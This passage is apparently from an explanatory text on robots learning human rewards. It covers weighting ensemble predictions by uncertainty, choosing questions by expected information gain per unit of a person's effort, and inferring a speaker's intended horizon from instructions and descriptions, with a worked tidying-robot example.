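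Metz and colleagues also tried weighting each model's prediction by the inverse of its standard deviation. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another predicts 8 with a standard deviation of 3. A plain average gives 5, and their weighting gives 3.5. If the two errors are independent and the models aren't biased, the most accurate weighting uses the inverse square of the standard deviation and gives 2.6. But none of these rules helps if a model's prediction is wrong and its standard deviation is small, and the researchers suspect that the models' uncertainty estimates weren't well calibrated.

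### Choosing the next question

A learner that can ask several kinds of question should pick the one that teaches it most for the effort. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, do this for robots. Their algorithm calculates expected information gain in the same way for several types of interaction, and lets the designer add a cost for each type. The types they discuss, such as demonstrations, preferences and corrections, are mostly instance-level, but the same calculation can include questions about features. One simple rule is to choose the question with the highest value of

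expected information gain / expected effort

The gain is the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward, the same measure used earlier to choose feature queries. Suppose the tidying robot has seen the owner choose the careful clip on a clear recording, so its beliefs are 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468. Watching and comparing two clips takes the owner 25 seconds, and naming a feature takes 5 seconds because she has already seen the clips.

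| Next question | Expected gain | Time | Gain per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the same two clips again | 0.12 bits | 25 s | 0.05 bits |
| Compare a careful but loud clip with a careless but quiet one | 0.44 bits | 25 s | 0.18 bits |
| "Which feature mattered most?" | 0.81 bits | 5 s | 1.62 bits |
| The same question, if she is right only 60 per cent of the time | 0.17 bits | 5 s | 0.35 bits |

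With the usual 90 per cent reliability, the feature question would remain the best choice until it took her more than 46 seconds to answer. At 60 per cent, the new comparison would be better once the feature question took more than about 10 seconds. The best level to ask about therefore depends on how well people know their own reasons and how fast they answer. It can also depend on the robot, because a robot that can't move carefully without being quiet can't show her the clips in the second row.

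A question about context may be worth more than its immediate effect on the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the recording was clear and asks her. If she hasn't compared anything yet, her answer won't reduce its uncertainty about the reward. After one comparison, the expected reduction is about 0.04 bits, less than any row in the table. But the same answer may apply to many comparisons she made with the same camera, and the robot can use it to decide how far to trust the next ones. A rule that looks only one question ahead doesn't count that later benefit, so a robot using it will tend to ask about context too seldom or too late.

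Questions can also burden people in ways that answering time doesn't measure. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that the most informative questions for a robot may seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering them. An owner who has just explained that she cares about her glasses may wonder why the robot is asking her to compare two clips of it mopping, and stop answering carefully.

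A robot that chooses every question also loses a source of evidence, because Jeon and colleagues argued that the type of feedback a person volunteers is itself informative. Sumers and colleagues apply the same idea to language. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the current decision, so the agent should generalize from it cautiously, while a description suggests that she wants the agent to use the information later as well.

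They built a learner that infers the speaker's horizon and reward together. It adds up the probabilities over all the horizons the speaker might have had in mind:

P(w | remark) ∝ Σ P(remark | w, H) × P(H) × P(w)

When this learner interpreted the mushroom guides' advice, its average reward on future patches was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a learner that took the advice literally. Learners that assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 and 0.91. One that knew the true number of patches scored 0.93, slightly less than the learner that had to infer it, because people didn't follow the theory exactly. Most of the improvement over the literal learner came from instructions. An owner who says "Put those glasses on the top shelf" doesn't mention fragility, but the robot can infer what the owner must care about for that to be the most useful thing to say.
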